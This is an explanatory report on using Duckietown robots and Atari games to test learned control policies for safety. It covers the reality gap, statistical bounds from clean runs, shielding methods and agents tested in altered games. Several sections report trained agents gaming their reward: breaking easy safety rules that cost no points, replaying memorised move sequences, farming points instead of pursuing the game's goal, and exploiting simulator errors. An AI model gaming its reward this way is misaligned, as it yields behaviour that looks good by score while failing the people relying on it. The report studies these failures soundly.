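# Duckietown and Atari as safety testbeds for learned control: what simulated tests show about deployment risk

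## Learned control, simulators, and the two testbeds

Learned control means operating a machine with a function that a computer has fitted to data, instead of with rules that an engineer wrote by hand. The function is usually called a policy. It takes in an observation, such as a camera image, and returns an action, such as a command to the wheels. In current work, most policies are neural networks. Researchers often study how policies fail in small environments, where failures do little harm. Two examples are the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977 that now runs as software on ordinary computers, and Duckietown, a miniature town with its own driving simulator and small camera-equipped robots. For safety, it matters which findings from these environments still hold for a policy that controls a heavier machine, and how anyone could tell.

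### One robot in one lane

Lane following is the simplest task in Duckietown. *Duckietown Environments for OpenAI Gym* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Golemo and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works in Gym-Duckietown, the town's original simulator. The policy receives one colour image from the robot's front camera, 120 pixels high and 160 wide. It returns two numbers between −1 and 1, one for forward speed and one for steering. The robot then moves, so the next image shows a slightly different stretch of road.

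This arrangement is a closed loop because each action changes what the policy observes next. If the policy steers slightly too far left on one frame, the next image comes from a position nearer the centre line, perhaps at an angle that was rare in the training data. The policy is likely to perform worse on unfamiliar images, so small errors can build up until the robot is off the road. The policy can also cancel an error by steering back. A test on stored images misses both effects because the policy's output doesn't change the next image.

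Lane following does not require learning. *Duckietown* (Paull, Tani and colleagues), the paper that introduced the platform, describes a hand-built pipeline that corrects the image for lighting, finds the lane markings, estimates the robot's position and angle in the lane, and feeds both to a simple linear controller. The pipeline ran ten times a second with a latency (the delay between an event and the physical response to it) of 110 milliseconds. Under normal lighting, its mean time to failure exceeded 30 minutes. When something goes wrong, an engineer can inspect each stage. A network that maps pixels straight to wheel commands has no comparable stages, so people judge it mainly by watching it run.

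### Reward, imitation and rare harm

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, define the problem in the standard way, as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward for each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Gym-Duckietown's default reward is high when the robot is close to a curve drawn along the right-hand lane and points in the curve's direction. The episode ends if the robot strays too far from the road or time runs out. Reinforcement learning needs a great many trials. Plaat et al. note that these are cheap in games but expensive on real robots, where they also wear out the hardware. This is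 much of the reason the field uses simulators.

Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations, which pair each observation with the action that a human driver or another competent controller took. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match those actions, so nobody has to write a reward. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (Daniele, 2023) describes a ready-made imitation policy for Duckietown that learned from 17 hours of logged driving. Good drivers seldom leave the lane, so the data contain few examples of how to return to it. This is a weakness because, in a closed loop, the policy's own errors will eventually take it out of the lane.

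Neither training signal measures harm. A cautious driving policy might earn 100 points on every lap, while a faster one earns 105 points on 990 laps out of 1,000 and hits a pedestrian on the other ten, scoring zero. The faster policy averages 103.95, so reinforcement learning favours it. A penalty that subtracted about 400 points per collision, in addition to the points lost on that lap, would reverse the ranking. But someone has to choose the penalty, and collisions have to occur often enough in training to affect the average. Two policies with nearly the same score can therefore differ widely in deployment risk, which is the frequency and severity of harm where a policy is meant to run.

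Competition scoring shows the same problem more plainly. The first AI Driving Olympics was a Duckietown contest held at a machine-learning conference in 2018. The organisers ran each entry five times and took the medians of distance travelled and survival time (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019, *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018*). An entry that crashes at once on two runs and finishes the other three has the same median survival time as one that finishes all five. Daniele's thesis also describes a learned entry that at first scored high for distance while only spinning in a circle.

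### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a program play Atari 2600 games and read the score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced it as a framework for developing programs that can play any game on the console. ALE wraps an emulator, a program that reproduces the console's hardware. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which gives 18 possible actions (3 × 3 × 2). The screen measures 160 by 210 pixels, and the program playing the game can act up to 60 times a second.

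*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook account, gives the Atari console's working memory as 128 bytes. These bytes hold nearly everything a game keeps from one frame to the next, including positions, lives, score and timers. A researcher can copy them and restore them later to restart the game from exactly the same moment, or read an enemy's position from them without image processing. The software can also pass the 128 bytes to the policy as its observation, in place of the image.

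The reward is the change in the game's score. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that, for each game, someone has to manually find where the score is stored in memory and what marks the end of play. Version 0.4 of the software covered 61 games. This reward is awkward for safety research because in most of these games losing a life doesn't lower the score, but only reduces the chance to earn more points. A policy can therefore score very well while losing lives in ways that a careful player would avoid.

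The Atari games are entirely deterministic, as the Farama Foundation notes in its current ALE documentation, so a program can reach top scores by memorising one good sequence of actions. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) added support for the alternative game modes and "sticky actions", under which the console sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one.

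### Duckietown: a town, a robot and a simulator

The physical town is built from interlocking floor tiles of straight road, turns, intersections and blank ground. Solid white tape marks the right edge of a lane, dashed yellow tape the left edge, and solid red tape the stop lines. A written specification sets these colours and positions, and Paull and colleagues state that the robot is guaranteed to be able to navigate any town that meets it. This makes experiments comparable between laboratories, but no such guarantee is possible on public roads.

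The robot, the Duckiebot, began as a chassis with two motors, one fish-eye camera and a Raspberry Pi 2, a computer the size of a bank card. Duckietown's own product page for the current model, *Duckiebot (DB26-J)*, lists wheel encoders (which measure how far each wheel has turned), a motion sensor, a forward distance sensor and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano computer, and gives an assembly and set-up time of four to five hours. The Duckiebots in papers from 2018 and 2026 are therefore quite different machines.

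Prices have risen with the equipment. In *NeoRacer*, Bandyopadhyay, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compare the Duckiebot with other model vehicles. They make a competing car, and the Duckiebot in their comparison has an older and much weaker computer than the DB26-J, but the prices give a rough idea of the range.

| What the money buys | US dollars | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts for the original Duckiebot | about 150 | Paull and colleagues |
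| Duckiebot as a kit | from 429 | Bandyopadhyay and colleagues |
| Older Duckiebot with a town track of about 3 × 1.8 m | 589 | Duckietown, August 2026 |
| DB26-J, no track | 749 | Duckietown, August 2026 |
| Duckiebot, assembled | 1,098 | Bandyopadhyay and colleagues |
| F1Tenth model racing car, assembled | 6,000 | Bandyopadhyay and colleagues |

Both products are sold with or without the onboard computer, so a complete robot may cost more than the two headline shop prices.

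Gym-Duckietown dates from 2018. Until then the Duckietown course had taught conventional computer vision and hand-designed controllers, but students and professors were becoming interested in deep learning, according to Pointers Gone Wild's *Building a Simple Self-Driving Car Simulator* (2018), a blog post by the simulator's developer. Gym-Duckietown draws the same tiles, signs, rubber-duck pedestrians and other robots, and its developers prioritised speed. When Duckietown later built an automated evaluation service, its engineers judged the simulation too unrealistic because it lacked motion blur and momentum, so they wrote additions. The organisation now lists Gym-Duckietown as legacy software and is moving its exercises to a newer simulator, the Duckiematrix. Most published experiments with learned policies used Gym-Duckietown or something derived from it.

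### What the small scale buys

*Learning to Play* reports that early experiments with deep networks on Atari used 50 million frames for training. At 60 frames a second, that is more than nine days of uninterrupted play, but an emulator on a modern computer runs much faster than the console. No laboratory could run a comparable number of trials on a physical robot for every idea it wants to test.

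A failure in either testbed also harms nobody, so researchers can deliberately cause failures. *Simulation to Reality* (Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of test methods for automated vehicles, describes three levels of testing. Simulation is the cheapest and the easiest to repeat. Small physical vehicles cost more but have real sensors and motors. Their failures still have minimal consequences, though their motion only approximates that of a full-size car. Full-size vehicles give the most realistic results but are too expensive for many research groups.

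Duckietown's main advantage over Atari is that it covers the two lower rungs, simulated and physical robots. In the 2018 competition, the same packaged program could drive either robot through an identical interface, so any change in behaviour came from the move between simulation and reality. The packaging cannot help if physical results vary from robot to robot. Daniele measured this variance and found it low overall, though higher between robots than between repeated runs on one robot, with similar results in Zürich and Chicago. An emulated Atari game has no physical counterpart by default. It represents only the game itself, so a gap between simulation and reality opens only when someone adds a physical console, screen or joystick.

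### The parts of the reality gap

The reality gap is the sum of all the differences between a simulator and the physical system it stands for. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, which belongs to one particular policy π:

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. A policy that does not depend on the background scenery, for example, may score the same when the scenery changes. But because J is an average, the performance gap can be zero even if rare harms, such as crashes, occur at different rates in the simulator and the real world.

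For a small car, the reality gap has five parts. The most visible is appearance, which includes colours, lighting, textures, and the clutter behind the track. Simple renderers also leave out lens flare and the distortions a real camera produces in motion. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues warn users that learned policies will probably overfit to the simulator without a transfer method. They provide one, domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy tolerates differences.

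Dynamics covers how the vehicle moves in response to a given force. It depends on friction, mass and momentum, and also on the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. Errors in the simulated dynamics add noise, but a policy can also learn to exploit them, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator. The policy can then score very well in simulation using a manoeuvre that fails, perhaps dangerously, on the robot.

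Simulators often simplify the sensors and motors that connect a policy to the world. Many add sensor noise of a fixed size, whereas real noise varies with movement, temperature and light. Simulated motors often respond instantly and in exact proportion to the command, while real motors have slack in the gears and a dead zone near zero where commands are too small to move them. The first Duckiebots had no wheel encoders, so they could not measure whether their wheels had turned as commanded.

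Timing is easy to overlook because a typical training simulator pauses while the policy computes. A real robot travelling at 0.3 metres a second moves about 3 centimetres during a 110-millisecond delay, so it acts on an image taken from its earlier position. At the 2018 finals, the organisers ran competitors' programs on a separate computer that controlled the robot over the local wireless network, which added a network delay to the control loop.

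The last part is the behaviour of others. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few simple reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about them. The physical Duckietown is of little help here because its pedestrians are rubber ducks. A policy can pass every test there without being tested on a child who changes her mind about crossing the road.

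How much these differences matter depends on what the simulator is used for. A simulator may have predictive value, if its results forecast those on the robot, or teaching value, if it reduces the real-world data needed for training. Researchers have to measure each separately.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a Duckiebot drives 20 laps and never leaves the road. Let p be the unknown probability of failure on a lap, and assume that p is the same for every lap and that laps are independent. The probability of n clean laps in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

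(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is close to 3/n. For 20 laps the exact formula gives 13.9%, so 20 perfect laps are compatible with a robot that leaves the road on about one lap in seven. For five clean runs, the number in the 2018 competition, the limit is 45%.

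By the same arithmetic, a mediocre driver can easily pass a short test. If a robot fails once in 30 minutes on average and takes half a minute per lap (roughly the length of the loop that Paull and colleagues plotted), it fails about once in 60 laps. It will complete a 20-lap test without a fault 71% of the time.

Stricter claims soon require much more driving. An upper limit of one failure in 1,000 laps requires about 3,000 laps without a failure, or 25 hours of driving, which a student could complete with a few battery charges. A limit of one in a million requires three million laps, or nearly three years of continuous driving. A fast simulator can run that many laps, so testers may be tempted to collect the evidence there.

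The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble deployment, and both assumptions are fragile in these testbeds. A fixed policy in a deterministic Atari game produces the same game every time, so 1,000 repetitions count as one trial. Laps driven on one afternoon share the same lighting, tape and battery state, so they are less independent than they look. Resembling deployment matters most. Three million clean laps in Gym-Duckietown put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. That bound applies to the physical robot only if the simulator produces the situations in which the robot would fail, about as often as the robot would meet them, which the lap count can't establish.

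## Atari agents checked against 43 safety rules

Passing every test normally gives only an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. In a deterministic Atari game, however, a deterministic agent always plays the same way from a given starting state, so one run from each allowed start covers everything that can happen. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) applied this idea to trained Atari agents in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They also built a shield, which replaces any action that would lead to an unsafe state.

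### What counts as unsafe

A safety property is a rule that labels each game state safe or unsafe. An agent breaks the rule by reaching an unsafe state even once. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 of these properties for about 30 games. Some apply to many games, such as never losing a life, and others to only one. In Assault, a shooting game, the player must not overheat the gun by firing too often, and in Freeway the player must cross a busy road without touching a car.

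The researchers singled out two classes of safety properties. A property is shallow if every violation could still have been avoided at some point in the ten frames before it, which is a sixth of a second at 60 frames a second. Assault's overheating rule is shallow because holding fire on the last frame before the gun overheats is always enough to prevent it. A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of the human reference score. Minimal properties can still require foresight. In Bowling, for example, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin.

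The same team's three-page conference version, by Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), covers 42 properties and six agents. It defines minimal properties as those that random play satisfies more than half the time, so satisfying one is little evidence of skill. The table gives examples, with the classes listed on the team's conference poster.

| Game | What makes a state unsafe | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
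| Assault | The gun overheats | Shallow |
| Double Dunk | The player steps out of bounds | Shallow |
| Seaquest | The submarine surfaces too early | Shallow |
| Bowling | The ball misses every pin | Minimal |
| Boxing | The opponent knocks the player out | Minimal |
| Freeway | A car hits the player | Neither |
| Bowling | The player fails to score a strike | Neither |

"Unsafe" is used loosely here. In the last row it means failing to bowl a strike, which harms nobody and takes almost perfect play to avoid. Giacobbe and Kroening acknowledge that their choice of properties is highly subjective. The number of properties an agent breaks therefore depends partly on how many very demanding ones they included, and it does not measure how often the agent causes harm.

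A program also has to recognise the unsafe states. Giacobbe and Kroening found the console's memory too hard to interpret, even for simple properties, so they used three other signals. The easiest is the life counter, which drops whenever the player loses a life. The second is the score. In Boxing, the player loses points only when the opponent lands a punch, so 100 lost points mean a knockout. The third is the picture, which is needed in games like Assault. There the player can lose a life by overheating or by being hit, and the life counter and score are the same in both cases, so the program checks for particular colours at particular places on the screen. Checking the picture took the most work and was the most prone to mistakes. An error in recognising unsafe states would undermine the whole check, even if the program followed every run correctly.

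### Following every run to its end

The check of one agent against one property has four steps.

1. Start the game and send a number of idle actions, during which the player does nothing while the game carries on. Each number of idle actions gives a different starting state, and the test uses 30 of them.
2. From each starting state, let the agent play until the game ends or five minutes have passed.
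3. Label every state along the way.
4. Count the runs that contain no unsafe state. The agent satisfies the property only if all 30 runs are clean.

A five-minute run at 60 frames a second has 18,000 frames, so the 30 runs contain at most 540,000 states. The console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1024 different patterns, a 309-digit number and far too many to check. The test needs only the states that this agent reaches from the starting points of those runs.

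To choose the agents, Giacobbe and Kroening ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each placed among the top five, and kept only those with published trained agents. This left A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow, to which they added DQN, an older standard. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, which made seven agents in all.

### What the agents broke

Seven agents were each checked against 43 properties, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 analyses (24%). IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no agent reached a safety score of 50%. 24 properties held for no agent. Only four held for every agent, and three of those were minimal properties.

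The shallow properties are the most informative because agents could satisfy them without planning far ahead. Every agent overheated its gun in Assault, although it only had to stop firing for a moment to prevent this. Yet some agents satisfied properties that look much harder for people, such as not dying. Training on the score plausibly explains this difference. An agent has to make progress to earn points, so training enforces the minimal properties as a side effect. But losing a life to an overheated gun takes no points away, and the extra shots may be worth the risk.

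Giacobbe and Kroening found a correlation of 0.69 between reward and the number of safe runs, so a linear fit on reward accounts for about 48% of the variation in safety (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Some of this correlation is built in, because several properties take their labels from the score and the researchers chose properties they expected to help an agent score well. Reward is therefore a weak guide to safety even in an environment where the two mostly align.

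In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and Kroening take this as a sign that their properties are robust to small random differences between runs. But the measure also pushes results towards zero, because a single violation makes a whole run count as unsafe. Suppose an agent makes a mistake once a minute on average, at random moments. Its chance of a clean five-minute run is e^(−5), or 0.7%, so it will probably fail all 30. An agent that makes a mistake every five seconds gets the same result. A score of zero therefore shows that an agent can't be relied on for five minutes, but not how often it fails.

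Fewer than a quarter of the analyses were free of violations. Counted by run, these results count against Giacobbe and Kroening's suggestion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, with only relatively rare violations remaining. The suggestion could still be true of individual frames, because an agent may spend nearly all of a run in safe states and still break the rule once.

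### What "exhaustive" covers

Passing this check is a stronger result than passing an ordinary test, because the check covers every possible run from the 30 starts within the five-minute limit. If the labels are right, the agent's failure rate under those conditions is exactly zero, with no need for a statistical estimate.

This certainty holds only if nothing else varies. If the 30 starts are only a random sample of the starts that matter, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. Even that limit is optimistic, because starts that differ by a few idle frames are hardly independent. Other researchers start Atari games from recorded human play, which leads to positions that idling would never produce. Noise during play is a bigger problem for this method. Sticky actions, which repeat actions at random, can split each run in two at every frame and soon create too many runs to check.

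A single run in which an Atari agent violates a rule proves that the agent can break that rule in the game it learned to play. A crash in a driving simulator is weaker evidence about a real robot, because the simulator's poor physics might have caused it.

The study is therefore good evidence that training on reward can produce an agent that plays skilfully and still breaks a simple rule it could easily have kept. That is a reason to test a learned driving policy for specific failures instead of relying on its average score. The proportions, such as 24 properties out of 43, don't apply to cars. The exhaustive check is also impossible on a public road, where there is no finite list of starting states and the same start may lead to different drives.

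### A shield that looks ahead

Giacobbe and Kroening's second contribution is a bounded-prescience shield, which checks the trained network's actions during play without changing the network. The name refers to the shield's lookahead, which is limited to H steps. Before each action, the shield works as follows.

1. Save the emulator's state, then play the agent's own choices forward for H steps. If no unsafe state appears, carry out the agent's first choice.
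2. If one does appear, restore the saved state and try other sequences of actions.
3. Among the actions that begin at least one safe sequence of H steps, carry out the one that the agent ranks highest.
4. If no action begins a safe sequence, carry out the agent's original choice.

The third step works because these agents score every available action, so a second choice is always available. In their introduction, Giacobbe and Kroening describe a stricter rule, that every continuation of an action must be safe, but their formal definition requires only one safe continuation. One is enough in a deterministic game because the shield also controls the later moves. In Freeway, the stricter rule would block almost every action whenever a car is within reach, because a player who steps back could still walk into the car two steps later.

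The fourth step limits the shield's guarantee. Giacobbe and Kroening call a policy "bounded safe" if it takes a safe path of length H whenever one exists. If none exists, every action meets the definition. A shielded bowling agent is therefore bounded safe even when its ball is already rolling past the pins and a violation is certain.

A path that is safe for H steps may also lead into a trap. After the agent takes the first step, H − 1 safe steps remain, and the shield has to find one more. If the agent has entered a dead end longer than H steps, the shield detects it too late, which is why shielding works best on shallow properties.

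### The cost of looking ahead

If n actions are available at each step, there are up to n^H sequences to examine. With the joystick's 18 actions and H = 5, that makes:

18^5 = 1,889,568

In the worst case, the shield examines all 1.9 million paths before choosing one action. Many paths share their first steps, so the emulator simulates about 2 million steps in total (18 + 18^2 + … + 18^5). At 6,000 steps a second, that would take over five minutes.

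| Steps ahead (H) | Paths with 18 actions | Paths with 3 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5,832 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.9 million | 243 |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 59,049 |

The right-hand column applies to a game such as Freeway, where the player can only go up, go down or stay put. Even there, the amount of computation grows exponentially.

The shield usually needs far less computation, since it tests the agent's own plan first and searches for alternatives only if that plan fails. Most states are safe, so it often needs to simulate only one path. It also keeps unsafe paths in memory from one step to the next. Giacobbe and Kroening therefore describe the overhead as minimal while the agent behaves safely. This pattern is awkward for a controller with a deadline, because the shield is slowest when the agent is in danger.

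### What five steps repaired

Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield on DQN and IQN with H = 5, again from 30 starts. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties, with no further training. Three steps of foresight were enough to repair every violated property that the researchers considered simple. The shield also repaired some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs, where they needed only occasional correction.

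The shield made no difference for many properties. DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 with or without it, and IQN had none on 21. Bowling's rule against missing every pin shows why a slightly larger H won't help in general. The throw comes hundreds of frames before the miss, and with 18 actions, even 100 steps of look-ahead would produce more than 10^125 paths.

The shielded agents earned only slightly higher rewards on average. Giacobbe and Kroening offer this as an explanation for the original failures, since training does little to reinforce following the rules if doing so hardly raises the score.

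### Why a robot cannot use the same shield

The shield needs an exact copy of the world that it can save, run forward and restore. An emulator provides one, but no computer can return a Duckiebot's tyre grip, battery charge and the movements of other robots to what they were a second ago. A driving simulator could serve as the copy, but its errors would then carry over to the shield, which might allow a turn that is safe in the simulator but too fast for the real floor.

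The emulator also pauses while the shield searches. A Duckiebot moving at 0.3 metres a second would travel about 90 metres during a five-minute search. Its speed and steering commands are continuous, and rounding each to ten settings gives 100 possible actions and 10 billion paths over five steps. At ten decisions a second, those five steps would cover half a second, or 15 centimetres of road.

Larger vehicles need more foresight than that. A car at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes two seconds and about 14 metres to stop. Two seconds is 120 Atari frames, so avoiding a stationary obstacle is far from shallow by the ten-frame definition. But a car has an advantage over an Atari agent, because stopping is often a safe fallback that engineers can work out in advance without searching every combination of actions.

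### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

The agents in the 2021 study were trained with older algorithms, so agents trained with newer ones might behave differently. Goodall and Belardinelli (*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, 2023) reused the safety labels with DreamerV2, an agent that learns its own predictive model of the game. Their shield uses this model to look ahead, so it doesn't need a copy of the emulator. In a single training run per game, the shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the results as preliminary.

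A larger study, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), followed within months and tested five games with DreamerV3, the next version of Dreamer. Before each action, the shield samples 512 possible futures, each 15 steps long. A separate network estimates the danger beyond that point, extending the lookahead to 30 steps. The shield accepts the agent's action only if at least 99% of the sampled futures look safe. Otherwise, a second policy takes over, trained to avoid violations and ignore the score.

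This design avoids the exponential cost because it samples what the agent is likely to do instead of trying every combination of actions. But the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on the model. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated chance of staying safe will be within ε of the truth, with high probability, if the shield samples enough futures and the model's error at each step satisfies

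α ≤ ε / n

where n is the number of steps and α is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real game assign to any event at the next step. They set ε to 0.09. Over 15 simulated steps, the model's probabilities may therefore be wrong by at most 0.6 percentage points per step. The proof requires this in every state, which they call a quite strong assumption, though they suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. For a robot, this turns the reality gap into a number that someone would have to measure, including in the rare states near an accident, where data are scarcest.

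The table shows the violations during training, over 10 million actions per agent.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with shield | IQN | Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 188,363 | Did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

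The shield reduced DreamerV3's violations in every game, from a 21% reduction in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master, but did not eliminate them in any. In Enduro, a racing game, both older agents crashed less often than the shielded one. Without the shield, DreamerV3 had fewer violations than both older agents only in Assault, so newer training methods did not make agents reliably safer in this comparison. Each figure comes from one training run, and the totals include violations from early in training, when the agent still played badly. They therefore don't show how many of the 43 properties a fully trained DreamerV3 agent would satisfy from the 30 idle-action starts.

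### Rules without foresight, and scores without violations

Some safeguards don't need to predict what will happen next. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote rules by hand for four Atari games, including Freeway. In Freeway, for instance, a rule forbids "up" when a car is close and directly above the player, and the program picks a permitted action at random instead. Unlike blockers that learn from a person's interventions, this method requires someone to write every rule. It also requires reliable object positions, which Nikonova and colleagues took from the console's memory. A robot would have to get those positions from a camera or another sensor, which would introduce errors.

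*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that replaces each action forbidden by a safety rule with the nearest permitted one. The paper assumes that this rule is available in advance. It returns to score as the main measure of success when it compares the guard with other safeguards on five Atari games. In Seaquest, for example, the agent's final average score is 3,062 points with the guard and 1,894 without it. A higher score is weak evidence of safety because the two were only loosely related in the 2021 study, and an agent could gain points while breaking as many rules as before.

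Cai and colleagues report one direct safety measure, the time until the first violation in Seaquest. The median was 9,634 steps with their guard and 4,156 with the next best method. If each step lasts four frames, as in the benchmark's training budget, those medians equal about 11 minutes and less than five minutes of play.

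## Atari agents in slightly altered games

Giacobbe and Kroening checked their agents in the same games the agents had trained on. A high score in those games can come from a strategy that relies on an incidental detail of the game and would fail anywhere else. Researchers look for such strategies by changing the game slightly and rerunning the agent without further training. Many agents with excellent scores then do badly, even in versions that people find easier than the original.

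### Memorised sequences and sticky actions

The simplest accidental feature of a game to exploit is determinism, which lets a program replay a winning sequence of moves without reacting to the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, its average score was higher than DQN's in Asterix (6,909 against 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 against 673), but much lower in Freeway (1.1 against 32.2).

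Sticky actions are the standard remedy. On each frame, the game repeats the previous action with a fixed probability, usually 25%, instead of taking the agent's new one. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that it has not taken effect after k frames is 0.25^k, and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. This hardly affects an agent that adjusts its actions to what is on the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or 0.3%.

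With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN scored 3,123 and 687. Each program trained under the conditions in which it was scored, so the results show that DQN can learn a slightly noisy game, but not whether a DQN agent trained on the deterministic game would cope with noise. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, reports that sticky actions usually lower scores but leave the newer Rainbow algorithm ahead of DQN.

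Starting each game with a random number of idle actions is a weaker remedy, because the game is deterministic again once play begins. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still perform well under this method, and that the idle actions have no effect in Freeway. The 30 starts used to check the 43 safety properties may therefore have amounted to little more than one distinct start in that game.

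Sticky actions vary only the timing of the agent's own moves. The colours, layout, rules and opponents' behaviour stay as they were in training, so an agent can still depend on any of them.

### New modes and a rebuilt Breakout

The original programmers of some Atari games added alternative modes to entertain people, not to test agents. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default mode of four games and then ran it in other modes. In a Freeway mode where cars switch between two speeds, the agent trained in the default mode scored 15.8, while one trained in that mode from the start scored 29.9, so the mode was playable. In Space Invaders with shields that slide from side to side, the corresponding scores were 259 and 754. Other modes were hard. In Freeway with faster and denser traffic, even the agent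 trained in that mode averaged only 4.8.

The games' built-in modes don't let a tester choose what changes. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore rewrote Breakout in their paper *TOYBOX* so that a tester can edit any part of the game at any moment. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. They trained two agents on their version with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points and the one trained for 50 million averaged 777, out of 864 for clearing both levels.

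The agents then had 30 attempts at each of several edited situations, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes' play. They coped well when the ball started at unusual angles. A ball launched horizontally can't hit a brick, but the better agent cleared the level at least once from the other angles. But after steep launches, it sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down the middle without making progress. When only one brick remained, the median time to hit it ranged from about 20 to 400 steps depending on the brick, with no obvious pattern.

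Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and trap the ball above it, where it removes many bricks quickly. Some researchers had suggested that agents learn this as a strategy. In their most revealing test, Foley and colleagues gave their agents a wall with a tunnel one brick short of completion and moved the tunnel around. The agents did not aim for it. One kept sending the ball to the right side and the other to the centre column, wherever the tunnel was. Foley and colleagues did not compare the agents with humans, and the brick and tunnel tests measured time, so they give no scores from altered games to compare with 407 and 777.

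### Editing the console's memory

HackAtari changes the original games instead of copying them. Its developers don't have the games' source code, so they work out which bytes of memory control which object and overwrite them during play. In Freeway, for example, ten bytes hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on the ordinary games for 10 million frames and then tested them on altered versions. They also trained separate PPO agents on the altered games, and had at least three people practise the original and play both versions.

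| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing: player has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway: all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
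| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong: opponent rests after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

The agent's score fell in all nine rows, while people's scores rose in every row except Boxing. The fourth column helps explain the agent's losses. An agent trained in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze scored about as well there as the original agent did in the old maze, so the new maze was no harder for PPO. The original agent had learned to navigate the old maze but couldn't use that knowledge in the new one.

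Donkey Kong and Kangaroo need a different explanation, because even agents trained on the altered versions scored zero. The fault here lies mainly in what the score rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. The altered version removes the monkeys, so those points disappear, and the PPO agents never found the reward at the top.

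The human figures are rough, with a standard deviation in Frostbite of 19,120 points around a mean of 29,360. People also scored much lower than the agent in ordinary Pong and Freeway, so in three of the nine rows (Pong and both versions of Freeway) the altered game only reduced the agent's score to about the human level or slightly below it.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that many agents follow the opponent's paddle, although a score of 19 would seem to show that an agent had learned to follow the ball.

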